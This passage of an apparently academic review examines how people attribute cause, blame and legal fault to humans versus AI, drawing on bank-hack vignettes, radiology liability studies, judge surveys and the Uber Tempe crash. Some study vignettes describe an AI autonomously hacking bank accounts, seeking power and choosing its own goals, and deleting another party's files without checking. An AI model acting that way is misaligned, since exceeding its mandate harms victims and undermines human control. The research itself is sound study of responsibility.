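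It is also hard to tell how much of an effect comes from perceived causation and how much from counterfactual thoughts. In the theories of Icard and Gerstenberg, people work out causes by imagining alternatives, so the two scores may partly measure the same process. The mediation test could have counted against the counterfactual explanation, but the data fit it. They would also fit several rival explanations.

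### An AI that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a case where a person and an AI both contribute to a crime, and compared blame with what people thought would have happened otherwise. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the outcome would have been without each agent. A low rating means that the agent seemed necessary for the outcome.

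In the first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and Henry 45. They also thought the loss would have been much less likely without the AI (16) than without Henry (38). The AI thus received more blame, as one would expect if people blame an agent more when they think its absence would have made the harm less likely.

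The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much of the plan came from Henry. Depending on the version, he told the AI to infiltrate the bank, asked it only to make money, or merely mentioned that he wanted to fund a political campaign. In the last version, the AI began to seek power and chose both the goal and the hack.

| What Henry did | Blame for the AI | Blame for Henry | Chance of the loss without the AI | Chance of the loss without Henry |
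|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 | 22 | 24 |
| Asked the AI to make money | 74 | 50 | 19 | 41 |
| Mentioned his political plans | 73 | 49 | 29 | 48 |

When Henry ordered the hack, participants blamed him almost twice as much as the AI, but their answers to the removal question were practically the same for both. Those similar answers make sense, since the hack needed both his order and an AI that could carry it out. The difference in blame therefore can't come from a difference in how necessary the two seemed.

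Participants saw Henry as less necessary and blamed him less when he asked only for money (second row) than when the AI followed his order (first row). They blamed the AI 27 points more in the second row, although it seemed about as necessary as in the first. In the third row, the AI had much more freedom than in the second because it set its own goal, yet participants blamed it no more.

### Swapping the roles

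In the earlier stories, a human gave the instruction and an AI carried it out. Carro and Lagnado reversed these roles in a third study with 160 people. An AI told Henry either to hack the bank or just to make money quickly, and Henry did the hacking. Comparing these results with the earlier ones shows how people judged a human and an AI for the same contribution.

| Contribution | Blame if human | Blame if AI | Chance of the loss without the human | Chance of the loss without the AI |
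|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 | 24 | 31 |
| Follows an order to hack | 87 | 47 | 29 | 22 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 | 41 | 46 |
| Chooses to hack when asked for money | 94 | 74 | 23 | 19 |

In every row, people blamed the human at least 20 points more than the AI for the same act, although their answers about what would have happened without the agent did not differ reliably between the two. Most of the experiments on car accidents found slightly more blame for the AI, but a bank hack is a deliberate crime and not a driving error. People may judge humans more severely for it because a crime depends on motives, as Bigman and colleagues found for discrimination.

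Each row compares two separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to judge a human or an AI. The participants in the role-swap study were also older, at 45 on average compared with 38. A seven-year age difference seems unlikely to produce gaps of 20 to 40 points, but the strangeness of the new story might contribute. Participants may have found it hard to take an AI seriously as a culprit when it orders a man to rob a bank so that it can run for office, and they may have seen the man who obeys it as foolish as well as criminal.

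### A developer who knew the risk

The most striking mismatch came in a fourth study, where Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer found during testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Henry then ordered the hack. Participants gave Henry 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. Yet they thought the loss would more likely than not have happened without Henry (59), but was unlikely without the developer (29) or the AI (24).

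Participants may have reasoned that if a company releases such a system to millions of people, someone else will soon use it to rob a bank. Wu and Gerstenberg's shipbuilding experiments suggest that being so replaceable should have made Henry seem less responsible. The removal answer for him rose from 24 in the earlier study without the developer to 59 in this one, but participants blamed him almost exactly as much.

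In another version, Henry asked only for money and then went grocery shopping, leaving the AI unsupervised, and the developer had not tested the system properly. Henry's blame was 36, compared with 50 in the story without a developer, while the AI's ratings barely changed. Learning about the developer's negligence seems to have made people excuse Henry but not the AI. Arnestad and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving a person the option to take over reduced blame for the AI as well. But a manual mode is available when the AI makes its mistake, while a developer's failure to test happens long before the hack. People may excuse an AI only when they can picture someone correcting it at the time.

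### Why equal removal answers don't settle the question

These results rule out a simple theory in which people blame each agent in proportion to how necessary it was. They count less against the idea that people blame whoever appears in the alternative that comes to mind. In a removal question, researchers give everyone the same alternative and ask how well it would have worked, which measures the alternative's strength and not whether it would have come to mind. Someone whose only spontaneous thought was "if only Henry hadn't asked" will still answer sensibly when a researcher asks about the AI.

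The formula of Icard and colleagues shows how removal answers can be equal while causal ratings differ. An agent's causal strength in the formula depends on necessity and on how often people imagine the agent behaving differently. When Henry ordered the hack, the removal answers imply a necessity of about 0.76 for him and 0.78 for the AI. Suppose people imagine Henry not giving the order in 90% of the versions they consider, because ordering a crime is abnormal, but imagine the AI not obeying in only 50%. Henry's causal strength is then 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.73, and the AI's is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.44. Participants also gave Henry a higher causal rating than the AI, 82 compared with 62.

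The study with the developer is harder to explain this way. In that study, Henry's necessity was only 0.41 and the AI's was 0.76. With the same invented weights, and leaving the developer aside, Henry would score 0.42 and the AI 0.43, but participants rated Henry at 86 and the AI at 54. Although more extreme weights could reproduce this gap, a simpler explanation is that participants rated Henry higher because he wanted to rob a bank. Both the path model and Alicke's theory give intention a large role that doesn't depend on which alternatives people imagine.

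Removal questions have two other problems. They leave open what takes the agent's place. Without the AI, Henry might have given up, or he might have opened a rival company's AI. The scale also runs the opposite way from the others, because a low number means the agent mattered more. Participants who have just rated cause and blame may not notice, and if some answer backwards, the averages for the agents will be closer together than they should be.

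### A hired killer

In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked people about crimes in which one person tells another to attack a victim. The crimes involve no AI, so the results help show whether the mismatch between necessity and blame is specific to machines. In the first of four studies, Adam gives Ben instructions for attacking Veronica, who dies of her injuries. Ninety participants divided the blame, giving Ben 54% on average. In all four studies, participants blamed the attacker more than the instigator.

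The last study, with 384 people, included the removal question. Participants thought the victim would still have had a 15% chance of being harmed without the instigator and a 23% chance without the attacker. The instigator therefore seemed more necessary to the harm, yet the attacker received more blame. The attacker seemed less necessary partly because participants thought it 69% likely that the instigator would have asked someone else if their first choice had refused or been unavailable.

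People also fail to blame in proportion to necessity when both agents are human, so the mismatch Carro and Lagnado found is not by itself evidence that people reason differently about AI.

Participants' answers about alternatives predicted some of the blame they gave the instigator. Those who thought the harm would have happened without him blamed him less. Those who thought he would have hired someone else blamed him more, perhaps because this showed how determined he was. None of the answers reliably predicted blame for the attacker. Cheung and colleagues conclude that something other than counterfactual reasoning must explain why people saw the attacker as more of a cause. They suggest that people may give weight to physical force, or to the fact that the attacker could better foresee the harm, since he knew whether he would go through with it.

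That conclusion may be too strong. When asked, people could judge the instigator more necessary but still find "if only Ben had refused" easier to imagine, because the attack came last and was violent. Cheung and colleagues did not measure which alternative people thought of first.

In the murder experiments, where humans filled both roles, people blamed the one who carried out the order more than the one who gave it. When an AI carried out the order to hack the bank, they blamed the human who gave it far more than the AI. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as less able to refuse. That fits the counterfactual explanation, since refusing is the obvious way for someone in that position to prevent the harm. But a murder and a bank hack differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation.

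A fifth study of the bank hack gave a similar hint. Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Henry asked only for money, participants blamed the tool more than the language model (79 versus 70), just as people blamed the attacker more than the instigator. Henry's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, even though his request was the same. Kahneman and Tversky's focus rule would predict Henry's lower rating, because the new story included much more detail about the machine but none about Henry. But participants may also have spread their blame over more parties, or taken the added detail to mean that the machine was more independent.

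### A commute that could have gone differently

Tsirtsis and colleagues changed the alternative while keeping everyone's behaviour the same. Fifty participants watched a car try to cross a small grid of streets and reach a woman's workplace in time. The woman and an AI shared the driving. Only she knew about road closures, only the AI knew which traffic spots were congested, and neither knew about accidents. During the trip, the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and she decided. The car always arrived too late.

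The 16 trips formed eight pairs. In each pair, the car took the same route and the woman made the same decision, but a traffic spot on the route not taken was congested in one version and clear in the other. She would have arrived on time by deciding differently if the spot was clear, but would have been late anyway if it was congested. The researchers showed one map of each pair as a mirror image so that participants wouldn't recognise it.

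Participants held the woman about 6.5 points out of 100 more responsible when the other decision would have worked. The plausible range for this effect ran from just below zero to nearly 14, so the result is suggestive but uncertain. It is still better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers varied whether the other decision would have worked and kept what the woman did and knew the same on both trips.

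They then tried to predict responsibility for each trip with a formula:

responsibility = a + b × expectancy + c × success + d × expectancy × success

Expectancy is how likely the woman was to make the other decision, given what she knew. Success is the chance that the other decision would have got her to work on time. The researchers estimated both by simulating the trips many times, and chose the four weights, a to d, to fit participants' ratings. The last term is a product like the one in Petrocelli and colleagues' potency formula.

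The formula's predictions for the woman had a correlation of 0.83 with participants' average ratings, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.38 for a simpler rule based on how long she had driven. For the AI, the rule based on driving time did better, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a formula based on whether the trip would have succeeded without the AI's help.

The experiment can't establish that people judge humans by what they could have done and machines by what they did, because the woman and the AI had different jobs. Only the woman decided who would drive, so she alone had made an obvious decision that participants could imagine going differently. Participants might judge an AI by its alternatives too if the AI made that decision and the woman only offered to help. Ratings of the AI also varied little between trips, which left less variation for any formula to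 explain.

The full formula predicted the ratings of the woman well, but expectancy alone did almost as well. Success alone did worst of the six versions the researchers compared. So participants cared more about whether she should have decided differently, given what she knew, than about whether a different decision would have helped. This favours theories in which people ask what a reasonable agent would have done, such as the path model, over theories based purely on whether the outcome would have changed.

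The averages also hid large differences between people. The full formula best described only 3 of the 50 participants, and driving time best described 21. Many participants may not have imagined alternatives in any detail, or at all. The outcome was also just a late arrival at work. People might think harder about alternatives, or less calmly, if the car had hit someone.

### Asking what comes to mind

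None of these experiments measured salience directly. The closest evidence is participants' own explanations, which they gave without being prompted with a particular alternative. After the first bank-hack story, 26% of explanations referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy, 18% to breaking norms and 6% to the agent's capabilities. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence that people did not blame the AI mainly for being the last agent to act.

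In Qiao and colleagues' study of the mental health chatbot, participants mentioned how directly an agent was involved in 19.6% of explanations when the therapist was human, but in 8.0% when it was an AI. This may help explain why they spread blame more evenly when the therapist was a chatbot.

Participants in both studies explained their ratings only after giving them. The "if only" task that Kahneman and Tversky used is a better measure of salience, as long as participants complete it before they hear any question about blame. Researchers could give the wet-road story to two groups, one reading about the woman and the other about the software, and count how many people in each group change each detail. A difference between the groups would establish only a correlation with blame. The experiment would still be a useful first step, because if both groups imagined the same alternatives, that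 would count against the counterfactual explanation.

### An experiment that changes only salience

To find out whether salience affects blame, researchers need to change how readily an alternative comes to mind without changing whether it was possible, how likely it was or how well it would have worked. Cheung and colleagues suggest asking participants to list the alternatives they can think of and then directing them to imagine specific ones. The earlier salience experiments that Malle and colleagues cite, such as the one about seat belts, involved only human agents. To explain why people blame humans and machines differently, a single experiment has to include both.

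For the wet-road crash, every participant could read that the pedestrian would have survived if the driver had braked half a second sooner or if the pedestrian had waited at the kerb half a second longer. The driver would be the woman in half of the stories and the software in the other half. Participants would then spend a minute describing one of the two ways the pedestrian could have survived in detail, before rating how much blame the driver deserves. All four groups would know the same facts about what would have prevented the accident, and would differ only in who was driving and which alternative they had just pictured.

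If salience matters, people who picture the driver braking should blame the driver more than people who picture the pedestrian waiting, whether the driver is the woman or the software. If salience also explains why people blame the woman and the software differently, the gap in blame should shrink when everyone pictures the driver braking. If blame rises equally for both, salience affects blame but doesn't explain the gap.

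A participant asked to imagine the driver braking might take the request as a hint that the driver was at fault. Researchers could reduce this risk by letting participants see a coin toss decide which alternative they describe. They should also ask afterwards how likely each alternative was and how well it would have worked. If those answers differ between the groups, the task has changed more than how easily the alternative comes to mind.

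The experiment would need about 1,200 people in each of its four groups, or nearly 5,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the task had completely removed a gap as small as the taxi experiment's 0.16 standard deviations. If the task only halved the gap, the experiment would need about four times as many people. It would be easier to start with a case like the bank hack, where people blamed a human at least 20 points more than an AI for the same act. A few hundred participants could then be enough to find out whether changing what people picture removes the difference.

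## Mock jurors and judges

In a negligence case, jurors or a judge decide whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have, which is a narrower question than how much blame the defendant deserves. They may also have to divide fault among several parties and set damages for the injury. To study these decisions, researchers give people a written summary of a lawsuit and ask for a verdict.

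### A brain bleed that the AI caught

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who misses an abnormality on a scan. They published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* under the title *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 of them and cancer for 682, according to *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the percentage who said no, siding with the patient.

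| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears contain an abnormality | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

More people sided against the radiologist when the AI had caught the abnormality than when there was no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer.

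Imagined alternatives could explain this. Without the AI, a juror imagining how the harm could have been avoided has to picture a more careful radiologist, without knowing exactly what that radiologist would have done differently. With the AI's flag, the juror can picture the radiologist believing it, which is a single decision that the radiologist controlled. The juror also knows that this would have worked, because the AI was right. The flag may therefore make the alternative both easier to think of and more convincing.

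But the flag is also evidence that the bleed was visible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. This hindsight affects all five versions, since every participant knew that the radiologist had missed something. Only the AI's flag showed that the abnormality could be found before anyone knew the patient's outcome. Jurors may also condemn a radiologist for the act of overruling a warning, which is different from simply overlooking a bleed.

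Bernstein offers another explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. He thinks people mistakenly believe that AI "gets everything perfect", which would make disagreeing with it look foolish.

Mock jurors sided with the patient slightly less often in both cases when the AI missed the abnormality too, but luck could easily produce differences that small. Some leniency toward the radiologist might be expected, since using the AI instead would not have helped the patient. With about 130 people reading each version, the study would more often than not have failed to detect a real drop of ten percentage points, so a failure by the AI may help the radiologist somewhat.

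### What the error rates changed

Both error rates clearly helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case they moved the verdicts in the same direction, but by only 6 or 7 points, which could be due to chance.

The effect of the false alarms suggests that jurors care about more than whether a different decision would have worked. The AI was right about this patient in both versions, so the radiologist would have found the bleed by believing it in either one. The false alarms changed how reasonable it looked to dismiss the flag. The commute experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues suggested the same conclusion.

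Bernstein and colleagues suggest that when jurors are reminded that AI makes mistakes, they become more forgiving of human mistakes as well. A simpler possibility, in the version where the AI also missed the bleed, is that jurors assumed the bleed was probably hard to see because the AI is rarely wrong about clear scans. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants that the AI often misses bleeds. That should make jurors even more forgiving if they only need a reminder that AI is fallible, but less forgiving if they treat the AI's miss as a sign of how hard the scan was to read.

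Jurors can also easily misunderstand such figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 patients have a bleed, and that an AI flags 95 of them along with 95 healthy patients. The AI has found 95% of the bleeds and wrongly flagged only about 1% of the healthy patients, but half of its flags are false alarms. If a lawyer quotes only the last figure, the AI may sound no better than a coin toss, and ignoring it may seem more reasonable than it was.

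### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

Two chemotherapy experiments help with the question of visible evidence because they involve no scan on which a juror could imagine seeing the answer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a doctor who gives a patient with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one. An AI has recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor follows or rejects its advice. The dose always harms the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

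Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, so only the AI's advice differs within each pair.

| Who judged | Standard dose: AI advised it | Standard dose: AI advised the other | Unusual dose: AI advised it | Unusual dose: AI advised the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
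| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In both US samples, people judged the same dose less reasonable when the AI had advised the other dose. The German results were in the same direction, but the difference was statistically clear only for the standard dose among the public and the unusual dose among physicians.

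People can therefore judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice even without a visible abnormality. The advice may affect their judgment by making the other dose easy to imagine, but jurors may also treat it as evidence of which dose a careful doctor would have chosen. Neither study separates these explanations.

The AI's advice changed Americans' ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI in those three years, during which ChatGPT came out. But the researchers also recruited participants through different companies and worded the question slightly differently, which alone could explain the drop.

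### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work affects the verdict, in a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives a blood-thinning drug, which worsens the bleed and causes irreversible brain damage.

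In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again after seeing the flag. Of the 142 people given the single-reading version, 106 (75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) given the two-reading version. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 53% is close to the share who had sided with the patient when there was no AI.

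Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the researchers did not investigate why the second reading helped, so any explanation in terms of imagined alternatives is an inference. The simplest such explanation, that more missed chances mean more blame, does not fit the result. Jurors could imagine the radiologist believing the flag in both versions, and the radiologist who looked twice had one more chance to find the bleed, so the second reading should have increased blame.

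It fits better to imagine the radiologist taking another look. This is a natural wish after a single reading, but after two, jurors have less reason to think that another look would have helped. However, they may also have seen the second reading as a sign of effort. Failed attempts to prevent the crash also reduced blame in the taxi experiment by Stojilović and colleagues.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* offers another explanation, that jurors reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. But deference is an odd explanation, since the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions.

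The radiologist who read the scan twice was also the only one to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. According to the preprint, this alone might explain the result. A version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag would separate the effect of the number of readings from that of their order. Asking participants to complete an "if only" sentence before the verdict would show whether they still wish for another look when the radiologist has already taken one.

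### Trial judges and a self-driving taxi

Professional judges might be less easily influenced by who or what caused an accident. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested this in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* by surveying 967 trial judges from the United States and Canada at training conferences. Some judges divided fault for an accident, and others set the damages for a similar one. In both tests, the judges read that a company's self-driving taxis and its human drivers had similar accident rates.

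In the fault test, a taxi hits a pedestrian who is crossing illegally and has just glanced at her phone to check that her daughter is home from school. Sunlight reflecting off a mirrored building interferes with either the driver's vision or the car's sensors. On average, judges assigned 52% of the fault to the taxi company when the car drove itself and 43% when a person drove. Under the rules these judges were applying, a victim who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing. The pedestrian would have received some compensation from 67% of the judges if the car drove itself and from 51% if a person drove.

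The judges divided fault between the pedestrian and the company, not the car. The extra nine points may therefore reflect a different imagined alternative, in which the company never put a self-driving taxi on the road. The largest difference in the taxi experiment by Stojilović and colleagues was also in blame for the company.

The identity of a human driver may affect blame almost as much as whether the driver is human at all. In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers named the driver Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn. Judges assigned the company 39% of the fault when the driver was Brad, 43% for DeShawn, 47% for Bonnie and 52% for the self-driving car. The percentages for the three named drivers did not differ reliably, and neither did those for Bonnie and the car. But 60% of judges assigned at least half of the fault to the company when the driver was Bonnie, compared with 43% for Brad, a difference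 too large to attribute to chance. An experiment that compared the software only with Bonnie might not have found clear evidence that judges assign the company more fault when software is driving.

The damages result is more surprising because the company had already accepted full responsibility. The judges only had to decide what a 31-year-old programmer should receive for pain and suffering, mostly from a stiff neck and severe headaches. They awarded an average of $330,000 if a self-driving taxi had hit him and $256,000 if a human driver had. The median was $100,000 in both groups, so the difference came from the extremes. When the taxi drove itself, 6% of judges awarded nothing, compared with 13% when a person drove, and the largest awards also tended to be higher for the self-driving taxi. An analysis that reduced the influence of the largest awards still found a reliable difference.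 However, more than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many because they felt they had too little information.

Fault had already been settled, so the judges had no legal reason to consider how the accident could have been avoided. Yet the result resembles Miller and McFarland's experiment, in which people recommended more compensation for a man if he was shot somewhere other than his regular shop. Being hit by a self-driving taxi is also unusual, and judges may have found the injury harder to accept because they could easily picture an ordinary day in which it didn't happen.

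Rachlinski and Wistrich list unfamiliarity as one of several possible causes. People also react more strongly when something that should protect them causes harm. In one study they cite, students awarded more punitive damages for a fire started by a defective fire alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. Judges might feel similarly about a car that is supposed to be safer than a human driver. Or they may have assumed that the self-driving taxi was going faster when it hit the man, because human drivers often brake at the last moment. The company's wealth can't explain the difference, since the same company owned both kinds of taxi.

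Awards also varied with judges' political views, in a way that none of these explanations obviously predicts. Judges who identified as Republicans awarded $365,000 on average when the taxi drove itself and $172,000 when a person drove, while Democrats awarded $430,000 and $409,000. The sample included only 86 Republicans and 135 Democrats, so a few large awards could have changed these averages considerably.

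Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges were biased against self-driving cars. That is a reasonable description of the damages, since the injuries were identical, but it is less clearly right about fault. As they say, a person can cause an accident through a moment's inattention, whereas a software failure may mean that engineers did not test the software properly. Judging the driver less harshly than the engineers is not necessarily a bias. The Texas judges took part between 2017 and 2021, when few of them could have ridden in a driverless taxi. Judges who use one every week may find an accident involving a self-driving car less unusual.

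### When the AI cannot be at fault

Under current US law, an AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages, so a court must assign all the fault to people and companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign the AI's share of the blame when they learn this. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees, each of whom judged two of four lawsuits over a loss of $100,000.

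In one lawsuit, a restaurant owner shares a server with the neighbouring electronics shop. He gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. To free up space, the AI deletes old files, most of which belong to the shop. The shopkeeper, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, sues the restaurant owner and the company that built and deployed the AI.

The researchers first taught participants three legal tests for fault. One was the "but-for" test, which is much like a removal question. The other two were whether a careful party would have acted differently and whether the harm was foreseeable. Participants then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI.

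Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks for both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They gave it some fault in about 37% of answers to the server case and 10% of answers to a case in which an AI's diet plan was safe but a friend's additional advice to fast caused the injury. One participant assigned the AI 65% fault for deleting important data without checking with anyone, and saw no separate fault in the company. People who saw more mind in the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to fault the AI in the stories, which is some evidence against mind perception as the explanation.

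Next, the researchers told participants that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In another case, an AI leaks an author's unpublished novel after an editor uploads it. Three participants had initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they then moved the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
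|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Nguyen and colleagues use this as the standard for their absolute measure, and count any noticeable shortfall in the company's share as blame that "leaked" to the victim or the user. By this measure, 8 points leaked in B's answer and 25 in C's.

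Participant B kept the victim, company and user in the same proportions as before and scaled their points up to total 100. The victim's 10 of the 85 points not given to the AI, for example, became about 12 of 100. Under the proportional measure, which uses this rescaling as its baseline, no points leaked in B's answer and about 17 leaked in C's.

Blame leaked by the absolute measure in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault (73%), and by the proportional measure in 26 of 95 (27%). The second count leaves out two answers that had given the AI all the fault and so had no proportions to preserve. The gap comes from people like B, who did not come to think worse of the victim relative to anyone else. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often people looked for a new culprit, although someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers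 for an employee will still see B's answer as unfair to the victim. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some participants may just have changed their minds, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included to show how often that happens.

Leaked blame can cost the victim money. In states that reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, the author would receive $15,000 less under C's second answer than under the first. In states that deny compensation to a victim who is at all at fault, he would get nothing under either answer.

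This shift in blame fits the counterfactual explanation, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test that explanation. When participants can't blame the AI, they may blame whoever else they can most easily imagine preventing the harm. The study materials made this easy to imagine because they stated what the victim, the user and usually the company could have done, such as backing up the files. They did not list what the AI could have done.

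Participants' answers about who caused the harm and who should or could have prevented it predicted how they ranked the parties, as the path model implies. With the AI removed, the party with more of these grounds for blame received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, versus 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But two parties with identical grounds received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, so the model predicts the order of blame much better than the amounts.

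### Explanations that follow the verdict

In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money, and an on-screen calculator updated the payments as they typed. Some learned a rule with a threshold. Under one such rule, a company with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay the victim's entire compensation, including the user's share if the user can't pay it. Only 10 of 258 answers under these rules changed enough to cross a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants whose rules had no thresholds.

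The few participants who crossed a threshold did not mention the money in their explanations. One raised the company's fault for the leaked novel from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. Another raised a company's fault from 0% to 10% in the diet case and now wondered whether it could have trained the AI to ask in several ways about existing illnesses. Alicke's theory predicts this, since the imagined alternative appears along with a decision to find more fault. But only seven people who crossed a threshold explained themselves, and they may just have thought harder about the case on a third reading.

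### What a written case leaves out

Jurors in a real malpractice trial spend days hearing witnesses and looking at the scan. Each side also hires a medical expert, and Tobia and colleagues note that one expert would normally argue for following the AI and another against it. An expert for the radiologist could show jurors how faint the bleed was, or explain what a false-alarm rate means. An expert for the patient could describe what a better radiologist would have done, which would help jurors picture that alternative even without any AI. The AI's flag may therefore matter less in a courtroom than in a short story where it is one of the few details.

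Mock verdicts also have no real consequences. Nobody goes bankrupt or loses a medical licence because of them, and participants don't have to defend them in public. Judges usually have to give written reasons, which might lead them to notice that they are treating the two taxis differently. However, Rachlinski and Wistrich found in earlier work that asking judges to explain their decisions did not make them rely less on misleading intuitions. Researchers can't easily check mock verdicts against real ones, because most malpractice suits settle before trial.

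Participants also did not deliberate, and discussion could make the differences larger or smaller. If researchers randomly formed juries of twelve from the people who read about the brain bleed, at least seven jurors would initially side with the patient in about 56% of juries if there was no AI, and in about 92% if the AI had caught the bleed. If juries usually end up agreeing with their initial majority, the 17-point difference in individual judgments would become a 36-point difference in verdicts. But discussion could also shrink the difference, for example if one juror asked how often the AI raises false alarms and this changed the other jurors' minds.

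## Real accidents and lawsuits

After a real accident, investigators, lawyers and journalists say on record how it could have been avoided, often with a lot at stake. An early case closely resembled the wet-road crash, except that the road was dry.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had turned into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) and Streetsblog (2019) used its documents to describe the last few seconds before the crash.

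| Seconds before impact | What happened, or could have |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar first detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| More than 4 | Uber's later software would have started braking, according to Uber |
| 1.2 | The software calculates that the car can no longer stop or swerve in time |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alarm |

In between, the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second pause before any emergency response to keep the car from braking for false alarms, and this delayed the warning. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

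The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. An interior camera showed her looking toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News.

The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists three failures by Uber as contributing factors: poor assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of operators, and too little protection against the complacency that sets in when people supervise automation. It attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The last factors it lists are Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

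The software's mistakes appear in this statement only indirectly, through Uber's assessment of risks. The operator comes first, which resembles the results of Awad and colleagues, whose participants blamed the person more when a person and a machine both erred. But the NTSB judges causes and does not assign blame, and it put the operator first because it concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. Unlike the drivers in the stories by Beckers and colleagues, Vasquez had time to react, because she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen without any alarm.

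"If only Vasquez had been watching" was therefore a strong alternative. But how likely she was to be watching depended partly on Uber, which relied on her attention but did little to maintain it. Two weeks before the final report came out, Streetsblog focused on the software and wrote that the late alarm left Vasquez "far too little time" to take control. That is true of a driver who is waiting for an alarm. People could therefore imagine the same few seconds going differently if Vasquez had looked up or if the software had warned her sooner.

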